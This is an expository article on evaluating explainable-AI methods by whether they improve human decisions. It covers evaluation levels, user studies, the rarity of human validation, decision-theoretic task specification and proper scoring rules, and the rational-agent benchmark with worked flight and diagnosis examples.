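# Judging explanations of AI models by whether they improve decisions, and how to read null results

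## Why test explanations on a task

A modern model computes its output using millions or billions of fitted numbers, and nobody can follow that computation by reading it. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that develops methods to try to show people why a model gave the output it did. An explanation is the information these methods give the user alongside the output.

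Explanations of AI models are usually meant to help people make better decisions. A doctor who sees why a model flagged a scan, for example, should treat the patient better than a doctor who sees only the flag. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves someone's decisions on a specified task. They also note that experiments have found little evidence of such improvement. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman points out that this result could mean either that the explanation failed or that the task gave it little room to help.

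### Kinds of explanation

Guo and colleagues consider a physician who has a patient's chest X-ray and must decide whether to order a biopsy, an invasive test for disease. A model trained on earlier X-rays gives a risk score, and the physician could see several kinds of explanation alongside it.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. On an image, these numbers usually appear as a coloured heatmap. One common method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many copies of the X-ray with different patches hidden and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the attribution. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on game theory, calculates how much the score changes when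 a patch is added to a set of other patches, and averages that change over the possible sets. The patches' contributions add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average score. LIME and SHAP can give different attributions for the same prediction.

An explanation can also consist of similar examples. The physician sees the earlier X-ray most like the patient's among those the model gave the same label. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have led to a different output. In the X-ray case, it is the most similar earlier image with the opposite label. More often, an algorithm constructs it by searching for the smallest change to the input that flips the result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000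 higher.

A written rationale is a sentence or paragraph in ordinary language, such as "The shadow in the lower left lung resembles earlier cases of disease." A human expert can write it, or a language model can generate it. Either way, it may not describe what the model being explained computed, even if it reads fluently.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, still uses their categories to organise the subject.

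Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher picks a formal property and computes it, typically fidelity (how far a simplified stand-in for the model makes the same predictions as the model), stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations) or compactness. These measures are easy to compute and repeat, and according to Stefanowski they dominate the literature. However, they don't establish whether anyone can use the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate for types of model that human experiments had already validated, but also allowed them for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. A compactness score is therefore evidence that an explanation is useful only if an earlier study has shown that compact explanations help people.

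In human-grounded evaluation, participants, who are usually lay people, do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, say what would have to change in the input to alter the output, or guess the model's output from the input and the explanation (called forward simulation). Stefanowski describes a recent survey of this type. Its 148 respondents looked at photographs of well-known animals, each with up to six heatmap-style explanations of how a neural network had recognised the animal, and picked at most two favourites. A method called ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, against 763 for ACE and 643 for RISE. Respondents with experience of XAI favoured ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without it preferred ACE. The survey measured which explanations people liked, but respondents didn't use them to make any decisions, so the results don't show whether ProtoPNet would help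 a person notice that the network had mistaken a bison for a lion.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users while they do the real work, such as diagnosing patients, or a shortened version of it. It measures the quality of that work, such as how many errors users find or how many diagnoses they get right. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well the same users do when other people give them explanations. This is the most direct evidence available for that application, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and the findings may not carry over to another hospital, model or kind of user. They hoped to record the performance of many methods on many real tasks in one large matrix, and to learn from it which quicker, less expensive measures predict results on real tasks.

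### Faithfulness and favourable ratings

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is desirable because an explanation that misdescribes the model can hide its faults. But a complete printout of a model's parameters is perfectly faithful, and the physician could do nothing with it. A less extreme example is a heatmap that correctly marks the region that drove the risk score but doesn't change the biopsy decision, because the physician had already examined that region. Guo and colleagues regard properties like faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding.

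Fidelity scores have another weakness, because two formulas can give the same outputs while relying on different inputs. Stefanowski cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti showing that a focus on high fidelity can mislead. Rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the features in the underlying rules as the number of features grew, and attribution methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weight.

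Asking users what they think carries a different risk, because people can like an explanation that misleads them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which participants saw the same biased model with different explanations. Participants trusted the model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies and finds that explanations tend to raise people's sense that they understand a model but have mixed effects on tested understanding.

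### The 2020 comparison of proxies with decisions

Buçinca and colleagues compared the easier measures with real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and for each one a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right three times in four. Its explanations either showed four similar plates that it had placed in the same category or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Every participant who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

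In the first experiment, a proxy task, participants knew the true fat content and guessed what the AI would answer. The researchers recruited 200 people online and kept 183 after attention checks. In the second experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves. Of the 102 people whose answers the researchers kept, 18 worked without AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

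| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding for oneself** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

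People who had to guess the AI's answers preferred and trusted the version with similar plates, while people making their own decisions favoured the ingredient list. Yet the people making their own decisions were 15 percentage points worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the ingredient list. Photographs of similar plates could make an error visible at a glance, as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. The guessing task did not reveal this difference, because accuracy there was the same for both forms.

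The researchers attribute the difference to attention. Somebody who must guess the AI's output has to study the explanation, whereas somebody judging a plate of food can skim it and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay attention, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the guessing experiment.

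The study also found that adding explanations helped. Accuracy was 46% without AI, 68% with the recommendation alone and 74% with explanations added. That last gain is less certain than it looks, because the control group had only 19 people and the published test treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, as its degrees of freedom show. The 15-point difference in catching errors is more reliable, because the same 65 people provided both figures and the test compared them person by person. Overall accuracy still did not differ significantly, because the ingredient list did slightly better on plates where the AI was right, and there were far more of those.

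After this experiment, researchers could no longer assume that ratings, or tests of how well people guess the AI's output, would rank explanations by how much they help people decide. The AI was scripted, the participants were online workers, and the topic was one most people know something about, but these limits matter little for a counterexample. One study of food photographs cannot show how often the rankings differ elsewhere.

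### How often researchers test with people

Researchers publish most explanation methods without testing them on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) spent three months working with a professional librarian to refine searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers. A broad search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning" returned 18,254 papers. Adding terms for human evaluation cut this to 253. Three reviewers scored each one, discarded 16 as off topic, and found some form of human study in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original total.

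The figure is best read as a minimum. The reviewers read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained one of their search phrases, so they did not count human studies described in other words. The search paired "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview", but not with "study". It would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study", the most common name for such research. The search also left out workshop papers and anything not in English, and the large total includes work that was not meant to explain anything to lay users or practitioners. Other counts suggest that the undercount may be substantial. Rong and colleagues found their 97 papers in just nine conference series over five years, and an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated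 with users. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

Few papers test explanations with people, whether the true share is nearer to 1% or to 20%, and many of the tests are weak. Suh and colleagues report that 13 of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants. Many asked questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Such a paper counts towards the 0.7% classed as validated, although it contains no evidence about decisions.

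### Explanations with other purposes

The main objection to judging explanations by whether they improve decisions is that people also want explanations for other reasons. Huang and Grote distinguish three. Justification concerns whether an institution should be using the model at all. Recourse means learning what would lead to a better outcome next time, as when a rejected job applicant finds out that one more internship would have led to an interview. Contestability means having enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes a right "to contest the decision". *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, adds that explanations can help a group of people challenge a whole system when the policy behind it is unfair.

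Explanations can also serve accountability. One reader of Hullman's post argued that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may sensibly refuse to rely on a black box, however accurate, and that explanations could be worth having just because they lead people to use the model. The most fundamental version of the objection goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who hold that people need explanations precisely where nobody has been able to specify the problem completely, as with safety, fairness or scientific understanding. If so, a test with a fully specified score may leave out what the explanation was for.

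Many of these aims nevertheless come down to decisions with a true answer. Guo and colleagues require only that a true state exists and that the person deciding is uncertain about it. An applicant considering another internship meets both conditions, because the extra effort either would or would not change the outcome, and the applicant doesn't know which. So does a developer looking for faults in a model. Stefanowski reports that heatmaps of a face-recognition network showed that it relied on neckties, which led it to misclassify people wearing them as not smiling. The developers then removed the unwanted concept, and standard measures of fairness between groups improved for most of the removal methods they tried. The same criterion applies to the radiologist, but with a different comparison. If the radiologist would otherwise work without AI, the AI with explanations has to lead to better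 diagnoses than the radiologist would make unaided.

Contestability is the most instructive example. For years it was used to argue for explanations such as LIME and counterfactuals, but once researchers defined it as a task, it supported different ones. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call a loan refusal contestable in the strongest sense when the applicant would in fact have repaid. They found that LIME and counterfactuals contribute little to contestability in this sense. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, that suggests the model is wrong somewhere near this applicant, but it does not show that this applicant's refusal was wrong. Better grounds for reversal are an incorrect entry in the applicant's data, overlooked evidence that would overturn the decision, or a conflicting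 prediction from an equally well-supported model. Huang and Grote, coming from philosophy, also find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data, and suggest letting people query the model a limited number of times with changes of their own.

Testing explanations on a task only partly solves the problem of incomplete goals. Experimenters can plant a fault that they know about and the user does not. Guo and colleagues describe such an audit, in which a researcher uses sparse autoencoders (a tool for breaking a language model's internal activity into separate features) to identify a bias in the training data. The score depends on whether the researcher names the right bias. But success on planted faults is indirect evidence about faults that nobody has thought of, which are the ones that worried Doshi-Velez and Kim.

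Some purposes of explanations have no correct answer to score against. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes over the decision-maker's norms, such as whether a school should penalise the use of generative AI in exams, or how many false accusations of cheating it may risk. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Seven fell outside their framework because they dealt only with perceptions, such as whether a system seemed fair, or with emotions and matters of taste, such as film recommendations. Researchers can measure perceived fairness, but such a study has no correct choice. The same is true if institutions owe people reasons as a matter of respect, whatever people then do with those reasons.

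A score can also measure the wrong thing. Another reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it, and then explains that the department mistreats women. Some students would enrol out of indignation. The explanation would make their decisions worse as scored by later regret, though it may make them better by the students' own values. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanation has to cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified, but doubted that this excuses much of the existing research, in which researchers struggle to state clear goals even in settings where they think a clear goal exists.

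## Specifying the decision and its scoring

A study with a clear goal starts from a fully specified decision. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* gives the example of an auditor who must "detect whether a model was trained on toxic data". This task could mean many things, depending on what the auditor sees, how the researchers score answers and how common toxic training data is. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, removes the ambiguity by defining each part of the decision separately.

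### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues explain the parts with an imaginary study in which people decide, with an AI's help, whether to book a flight.

The states are the possible facts that the result depends on and that the person doesn't know when deciding. Here there are two: the flight leaves on time or it leaves late. The actions are the available choices, to book or not to book. The signal is everything the person sees before choosing, such as the airline, the departure time, recent delays, the AI's prediction and any explanation of it. The scoring rule gives a number to each combination of action and state, in this case an amount of money:

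| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| **Book** | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| **Don't book** | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

States, actions and scoring rule make up the decision task. To work out which answers are good, researchers also need the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each signal occurring together with each state. Guo and colleagues call the task and this distribution together a decision problem. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the study uses 100 flights and that the only signal is a risk label from the AI:

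| AI's label | On time | Late | Chance of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Raised risk | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| All flights | 75 | 25 | 25% |

The bottom row shows the base rate, or prior, which is the probability of a delay before anyone sees a label. The two figures above it are posteriors, the probabilities of a delay after seeing each label. If π(v, θ) is the joint probability of signal v and state θ, the posterior for θ given v is π(v, θ) divided by the sum of π(v, θ′) over all states θ′. For a raised-risk label, the posterior probability of a delay is 20 / (30 + 20), or 40%.

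### The probability at which the best action changes

Let p be the probability of a delay. The expected payoffs are:

- Book: 0.5(1 − p) − 1p = 0.5 − 1.5p
- Don't book: −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = −0.5 + 1.3p

The two are equal when 2.8p = 1, so p = 5/14, or about 36%. Booking pays more only when p is below that. The best policy is therefore to book the low-risk flights and refuse the raised-risk ones, even though most raised-risk flights leave on time. Refusing a flight that then leaves on time costs 50 cents, but it was still the best decision given what the person knew. This is why Hullman and colleagues compare people with the best possible use of the signal, not with someone who knows how each flight turned out.

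### What participants need to know

According to Hullman, researchers must at least tell participants the actions, the states, the scoring rule and the base rate. Otherwise participants have to guess, and sensible people will make different guesses.

A wrong guess about the base rate can reverse the best action. In the example, the AI gives the raised-risk label to 80% of late flights and 40% of punctual ones. A participant might know these two rates but assume that only one flight in ten is late. Out of 100 flights, this person expects 8 late ones and 36 punctual ones to carry the label. Under that assumption, a labelled flight has an 8 in 44, or 18%, chance of being late, so booking is the right choice. The researchers, who know that one flight in four is late, would record that choice as ignoring a warning.

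Researchers can state the base rate, show the posterior with each flight, or let participants study past flights and their outcomes. Telling participants the outcome after each decision also conveys the information, but slowly, and the best answer can change as they learn. What researchers tell participants must also be true of the flights in the study. Hullman and colleagues found that some studies quoted a model's accuracy on one set of cases, then showed participants cases where its accuracy differed.

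The scoring rule matters just as much, because it determines what an answer means. Suppose the instructions give the dollar payoffs above, but the researchers later count correct choices, meaning punctual flights booked and late ones refused. Two participants who each judge all 100 flights would get these results:

| | Total payoff | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Books only low-risk flights | $18.50 | 65 |
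| Books every flight | $12.50 | 75 |

The first participant follows the best possible policy under the payoffs in the instructions, but makes fewer correct choices than someone who never looked at the AI's labels. Counting correct choices treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so the best action changes at a 50% chance of delay, and no flight in the example has a chance that high.

This can badly mislead a study of explanations. If an explanation persuaded people who had been booking every flight to refuse the raised-risk ones, it would raise their earnings by almost half, but researchers scoring accuracy would report that it had reduced accuracy by ten percentage points.

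### The review of 39 studies

Hullman and colleagues checked how often published research meets these requirements. They randomly sampled studies from a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions published at computing conferences between 2018 and 2021. The framework applied to 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 (26%) gave participants enough information to work out the best answer in at least one condition, and 7 of these did so in every condition. Another 4 papers gave too little detail to tell.

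Scoring was also a common problem. In 25 of the 39 studies, researchers analysed the answers under a different rule from the one that set participants' pay. At least 14 paid everyone the same amount whatever they answered, so a participant who cared only about money had no reason to try.

These counts depend on judgement. In an earlier version, which Jessica Hullman summarised on a blog, 6 of 35 studies (17%) met the standard. The two coders divided the papers and discussed only the difficult ones. Most of the studies fell short in both versions.

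The review undermines claims that people decided badly, but not findings that randomly assigned groups behaved differently. Hullman and colleagues imagine a flight study with 500 participants who know that the AI is right 80% of the time but not how often flights are late. The group that sees explanations follows wrong advice significantly more often than the group that sees only predictions and confidence scores. The researchers could conclude that the explanations changed what people did, but not that people relied on the AI too much, because nobody in the study could work out how much reliance was right.

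The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is one of the 39. The reviewers judged that its participants lacked the information to find the best answer and were paid a flat amount. Participants caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates than when they saw an ingredient list, and that difference between the two displays still holds. However, the experiment does not show how far either group fell short of the best possible performance.

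In 3 of the 39 studies, only some conditions gave participants enough information, so differences between groups need more care to interpret. For example, a group that gets extra information about the base rate may do better because of that information and not because of its explanation.

A null result is harder to interpret when researchers don't fully specify the decision problem. If participants pursue different goals, their scores vary more, which makes a real effect harder to detect. An explanation may also have helped people with the task as they understood it without improving the score the researchers calculated afterwards.

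### Asking for probabilities as well as actions

An action shows only which side of the threshold a person's belief is on. Someone who refuses a raised-risk flight may estimate the chance of delay at 40%, which is correct, or at 95%, which is a serious misreading. Asking for the probability distinguishes these cases and helps identify the cause of a bad decision. Someone who books the flight after estimating a 60% chance of delay has failed to act on their own belief, whereas someone who books it after estimating 5% has misread the signal.

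People need a reason to report what they really believe. A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if nobody can expect to do better by reporting something else, and strictly proper if every other report is expected to do worse. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score. For a yes/no event, its usual form is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who believes that a delay has a 40% chance and reports r expects a penalty of

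0.4(1 − r)² + 0.6r² = 0.24 + (r − 0.4)²,

which is smallest when r is 0.4.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against the linear score, which awards points in proportion to the probability the person gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, the same person expects a score of 0.4r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 − 0.2r, which is highest when they report r = 0.

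Researchers can turn any decision task into a question about probabilities. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that they can do this by finding the best action for the reported belief and scoring the report by that action's payoff. In the flight study, reports below 36% would receive the payoff for booking, and reports above 36% would receive the payoff for not booking. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 40% and 95% receive the same payoff. Researchers who want the exact belief need a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score. They can then safely apply other scoring rules to the same reports, which they could not do with actions.

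*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found a change that yes/no answers from participants would have missed. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were of a cancerous type. The researchers told them that half the cells were of this type, and a Brier score determined their chance of a $4 bonus. Between the first and last rounds, all participants saw output from the same AI, which was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were less confident than its accuracy justified, another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, and the third saw only its yes/no verdicts.

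In the last round, without the AI, accuracy was up by 3 to 4 percentage points in every group, with no sign of a difference between groups. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the event occurs, improved only in the group that had seen the cautious probabilities, where calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The experiment tested learning from an AI, not explanations, but the same measurements would suit a study of explanations.

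Eliciting beliefs also has practical problems. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked students to report a probability that the instructions had already given them. A Brier-type rule set their chance of winning $8, and the researchers told everyone that honest reporting gave the best chance. Among students who also saw exactly how each report affected their chances, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% among those who did not. The extra false reports were mostly shifted towards 50%. A student who knew that the probability was 80% but reported 70% reduced their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and had a much higher chance of winning if the less likely outcome occurred.

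This complicates the advice to tell participants how they will be scored. Payoffs for actions need to be explicit because they define the task. When participants report probabilities, it seems safer to tell them that honest reports pay best and to provide the formula on request. In the blood-cell experiment, the bonus was explained in words: confidence improves the chances of getting it when the answer is right and sharply reduces them when the answer is wrong.

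Asking participants how confident they are in their answer can also affect the decision. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, study cases in which researchers pay people for accurately stating how likely their own answer is to be correct. A participant might then choose an answer because its correctness is easier to predict. Hiding the confidence question until after the choice is unlikely to work when a session repeats the choice and the question many times. Asking about the flight instead avoids this problem, because the payment no longer depends on which answer the participant chose.

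### Realism and control

Some researchers don't tell participants the base rate or the scoring rule, because people outside the laboratory also have to rely on their own experience. Jessica Hullman considers this a mistake, because people in an experiment don't have the goals and beliefs they would have in real life. For example, an online participant lacks a traveller's reason to check a flight carefully, because being late would not matter to them.

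A realistic task can also lack a best answer. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which participants see forecasts for ten elections, decide whether to vote in each, and earn 25 cents each time their candidate wins. Voting is free, and the researchers simulate the results without counting participants' votes, so neither choice is better. If voting cost 25 cents and the instructions explained the simulation, the best answer would be never to vote, and the study would measure how many people had misunderstood the simulation. Full instructions are necessary, but they aren't enough to make a task worth studying.

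In some settings, researchers cannot fully specify the decision problem. A reader of Hullman's blog post who works on predicting when hospital patients will deteriorate pointed out that clinicians' possible actions range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling the resuscitation team. The true state is also hard to establish, because a patient treated in time never has the predicted crisis. For such cases, Hullman and colleagues suggest first running a descriptive study to learn what people in that setting value, then giving those values to new participants as a scoring rule. The decision problem can also include expert knowledge that the model lacks, if researchers first record each expert's unaided judgement and treat it as part of the signal.

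A well-specified task gives an interpretable result, but that result may not hold for other tasks. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which explanations highlighted words in a text. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, highlighting raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. When they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, four versions of highlighting changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The experiments also used different models and participants, so the task may not explain the whole gap. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, point out that performance always depends partly on how useful the displayed information is for the task. In the flight example, scoring people on correct choices instead of dollar payoffs is enough to make the AI's label useless. A finding is more likely to carry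 over to another task when the base rate, the consequences of errors, the strength of the signal and the users' own knowledge are all similar.

### When people disagree about the costs of errors

Often nobody can say exactly how much worse one error is than another. Guo and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. In their example, a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, while doing no biopsy scores ε, a number between 0 and 1. A biopsy is the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above ε, so doctors who disagree about ε disagree about how likely the disease must be to justify a biopsy.

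Researchers can deal with this by testing many thresholds. A V-shaped scoring rule represents a choice between two actions with a threshold μ, called the kink. For thresholds up to 50%, a person loses 1 point for missing the event and μ/(1 − μ) points for a false alarm. At a threshold of 25%, a false alarm loses a third as many points as a miss. At 50%, the two errors lose the same number, as they do when decisions are scored by ordinary accuracy. The rule is named for the shape of the graph of the best expected score against the person's belief, which is lowest at the threshold, where the choice is hardest.

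When there are only two states, all the other rules can be built from these rules. If one signal allows at least as good a score as another at every threshold, it does so for every decision problem. It is then more informative in the Blackwell order.

Many pairs of signals have no such ranking, because each signal is better for some people. The label in the flight example separates flights with a 10% chance of delay from those with a 40% chance, so it can improve decisions only for people whose threshold lies between those figures. Suppose a second label splits the same 100 flights into 90 with a 20% chance and 10 with a 70% chance. A traveller with a threshold of 15% can use only the first label, while one with a threshold of 50% can use only the second.

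In the blood-cell experiment, the researchers used the Blackwell order to examine what participants had learned. They first corrected everyone's answers for general over- or underconfidence, then compared the last round with the first across all thresholds. The answers had become only slightly more informative, and the gain was no larger in the groups that had seen probabilities. The better-calibrated group had apparently learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells to doubt more. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers judged the curves by eye.

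When people disagree about how bad each kind of error is, Guo and colleagues propose a worst-case figure, which is the smallest amount that case information could add to the score at any threshold from 0 to 1. Over that full range the minimum is always zero, because at a threshold of 0 or 1 the same action is best regardless of the case information. Researchers therefore have to restrict the range to thresholds that real users might hold, and should do so before they see the results.

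Reporting only an average Brier score still involves a choice about how much each decision threshold counts. Gneiting and Raftery explain that every proper score for a yes/no event weights the possible thresholds in some way, and that the Brier score weights them all equally. An explanation could therefore improve the average mainly by helping at thresholds that no doctor would use.

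## Calculating how much could be gained

Once a decision problem is fully specified, researchers can calculate, before recruiting anyone, how much people's decisions could improve. Guo and colleagues do this by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always takes the action with the highest expected score. On average, no one who sees the same signals can do better than this decision-maker. The calculation compares how well the ideal decision-maker does with and without information about the individual case.

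### The formulas and a worked example

Let u(a, θ) be the score for taking action a when the true state is θ, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. The prior-only baseline is

R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, θ)].

This is the best expected score for someone who knows only how common each state is, and so has no reason to treat one case differently from another. The benchmark for a signal V is

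R(V) = Eᵥ[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | V = v] ].

For each possible signal v, the ideal decision-maker calculates the expected score of every action and picks the best. The benchmark R is the average of those best scores, weighted by how often each signal occurs. If X stands for the features of the case, the theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅).

Suppose a doctor must say whether each of 100 patients is ill, and 40 of them are. Every scan shows one of four patterns:

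| Scan pattern | Patients | Ill | Chance of illness | Best diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 24 | 96% | Ill | 24 |
| B | 25 | 11 | 44% | Well | 14 |
| C | 25 | 4 | 16% | Well | 21 |
| D | 25 | 1 | 4% | Well | 24 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% | | 83 |

The score is accuracy. Without the scans, the doctor does best by calling everybody well, which is right for 60 of the 100 patients, so the baseline is 0.60. With the scans, the best policy is right for 83, so the benchmark is 0.83 and the theoretic value is the difference, 0.23. Even the ideal doctor makes 17 errors with these scans, missing 16 ill patients and telling one healthy patient that they are ill.

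The whole gain comes from pattern A, because for the other three patterns the best diagnosis is "well", which the doctor would have said without a scan. An explanation that helped doctors tell pattern B from pattern D therefore could not improve the ideal doctor's accuracy, even though illness is eleven times as common in B as in D.

A different scoring rule changes both the size of the gain and where it comes from. Under the earlier biopsy rule, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if the patient is healthy, and no biopsy scores ε, set here to 0.3. Without scans, the best policy is now to biopsy everyone, which averages 0.40. With scans, the doctor biopsies only patients with patterns A and B and averages (0.96 + 0.44 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.50. The theoretic value is therefore 0.10, and it comes from no longer biopsying patients with patterns C and D.

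### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker

The formula for the theoretic value includes neither the model's prediction nor the explanation. Guo and colleagues can leave both out because of a result they prove about an explanation z computed from the case features x and the prediction ŷ.

1. The method follows a fixed procedure, so anyone who knows x and ŷ could run it and obtain z.
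2. By the rules of probability, p(x, ŷ, z | θ) = p(z | x, ŷ, θ) × p(x, ŷ | θ). For the explanation that the method actually produces, the first factor is 1, whether the patient is ill or well.
3. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the chance of illness given x, ŷ and z is the same as the chance given x and ŷ.
4. Equal probabilities lead to the same best action and the same expected score. Therefore R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

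The model computes its prediction from the features, so the same steps show that the prediction is redundant too, and R(X, Ŷ) = R(X).

This is a special case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. One signal is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other without knowing the true state, perhaps by adding random noise. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states that one signal allows at least as high an expected score as a second in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. LIME chooses at random which patches to hide, so it can produce slightly different heatmaps for the same scan. The conclusion still holds, because a garbling can include random noise and this noise does not depend on whether the patient is ill.

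In the example, suppose the model labels patterns A and B high risk and C and D low risk. Its heatmap marks the heart for A and C, and the lungs for B and D.

| What the ideal doctor sees | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | 60 |
| Heatmap | 66 |
| Prediction | 80 |
| Prediction and heatmap | 83 |
| Scan | 83 |
| Scan, prediction and heatmap | 83 |

The first of the proof's three assumptions is that the person sees every feature the model used. A doctor who sees only the prediction can gain from the heatmap, as the table shows, because the heatmap contains some information about the scan. Real doctors may also know things that the model doesn't, perhaps from talking to the patient, and then R(X) is no longer an upper limit on their performance. Guo and colleagues check for this by testing whether adding people's own decisions to the features raises the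 benchmark. If it does, the higher figure becomes the upper limit.

The model must also stay the same from case to case. In an audit of whether a language model learned from toxic text, the state is a property of the model, and an explanation may contain evidence about that property that the input and output lack.

Finally, the ideal doctor already knows that 24 of the 25 patients with pattern A are ill. A real doctor might not know this but could learn it from an explanation that shows similar past patients and what happened to them.

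### How explanations can help real people

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker who could benefit from an explanation that is redundant for the ideal one.

Some people don't get all the information that the features contain. For example, a doctor who can't tell pattern A from pattern B, or C from D, can get at most 80 diagnoses right. The model's prediction doesn't help, because it also groups A with B and C with D. The heatmap separates A from B, which raises the doctor's maximum to 83. According to Guo and colleagues, anyone who presents an explanation is assuming that people can learn about the state more easily from the explanation than from the features.

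Others have the right beliefs but don't consistently choose the best action. A doctor might know all four probabilities and still diagnose illness in each group as often as it occurs, diagnosing it in 96% of the patients with pattern A, 44% of those with pattern B, and so on. This doctor would get about 77 diagnoses right on average, compared with 80 from always following the model. An explanation could help by letting the doctor judge how likely the prediction is to be right, for instance by checking whether the heatmap marks the areas a doctor would look at. The same check can mislead if the heatmap looks sensible but the prediction is wrong.

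Both doctors already know something about the task. Someone who doesn't know how scans or predictions relate to illness has nothing to compare a heatmap with. Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation can help such a person only if it contains direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

If the three assumptions hold, an explanation can help only by making up for flaws in how people use information they already have. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers who propose a new explanation method should also describe how they expect people to use it.

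### Independent and contextual value

An explanation can contain clues to the true state, or it can lead people to make better use of the features. To keep these apart, Guo and colleagues split the theoretic value in two:

- Independent value is R(Z) − R(∅), the gain for an ideal decision-maker who sees only the explanation.
- Contextual value is R(X) − R(Z), the further gain from seeing the features.

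In the example, the heatmap alone raises the score from 0.60 to 0.66, so its independent value is 0.06. The contextual value is the remaining 0.17.

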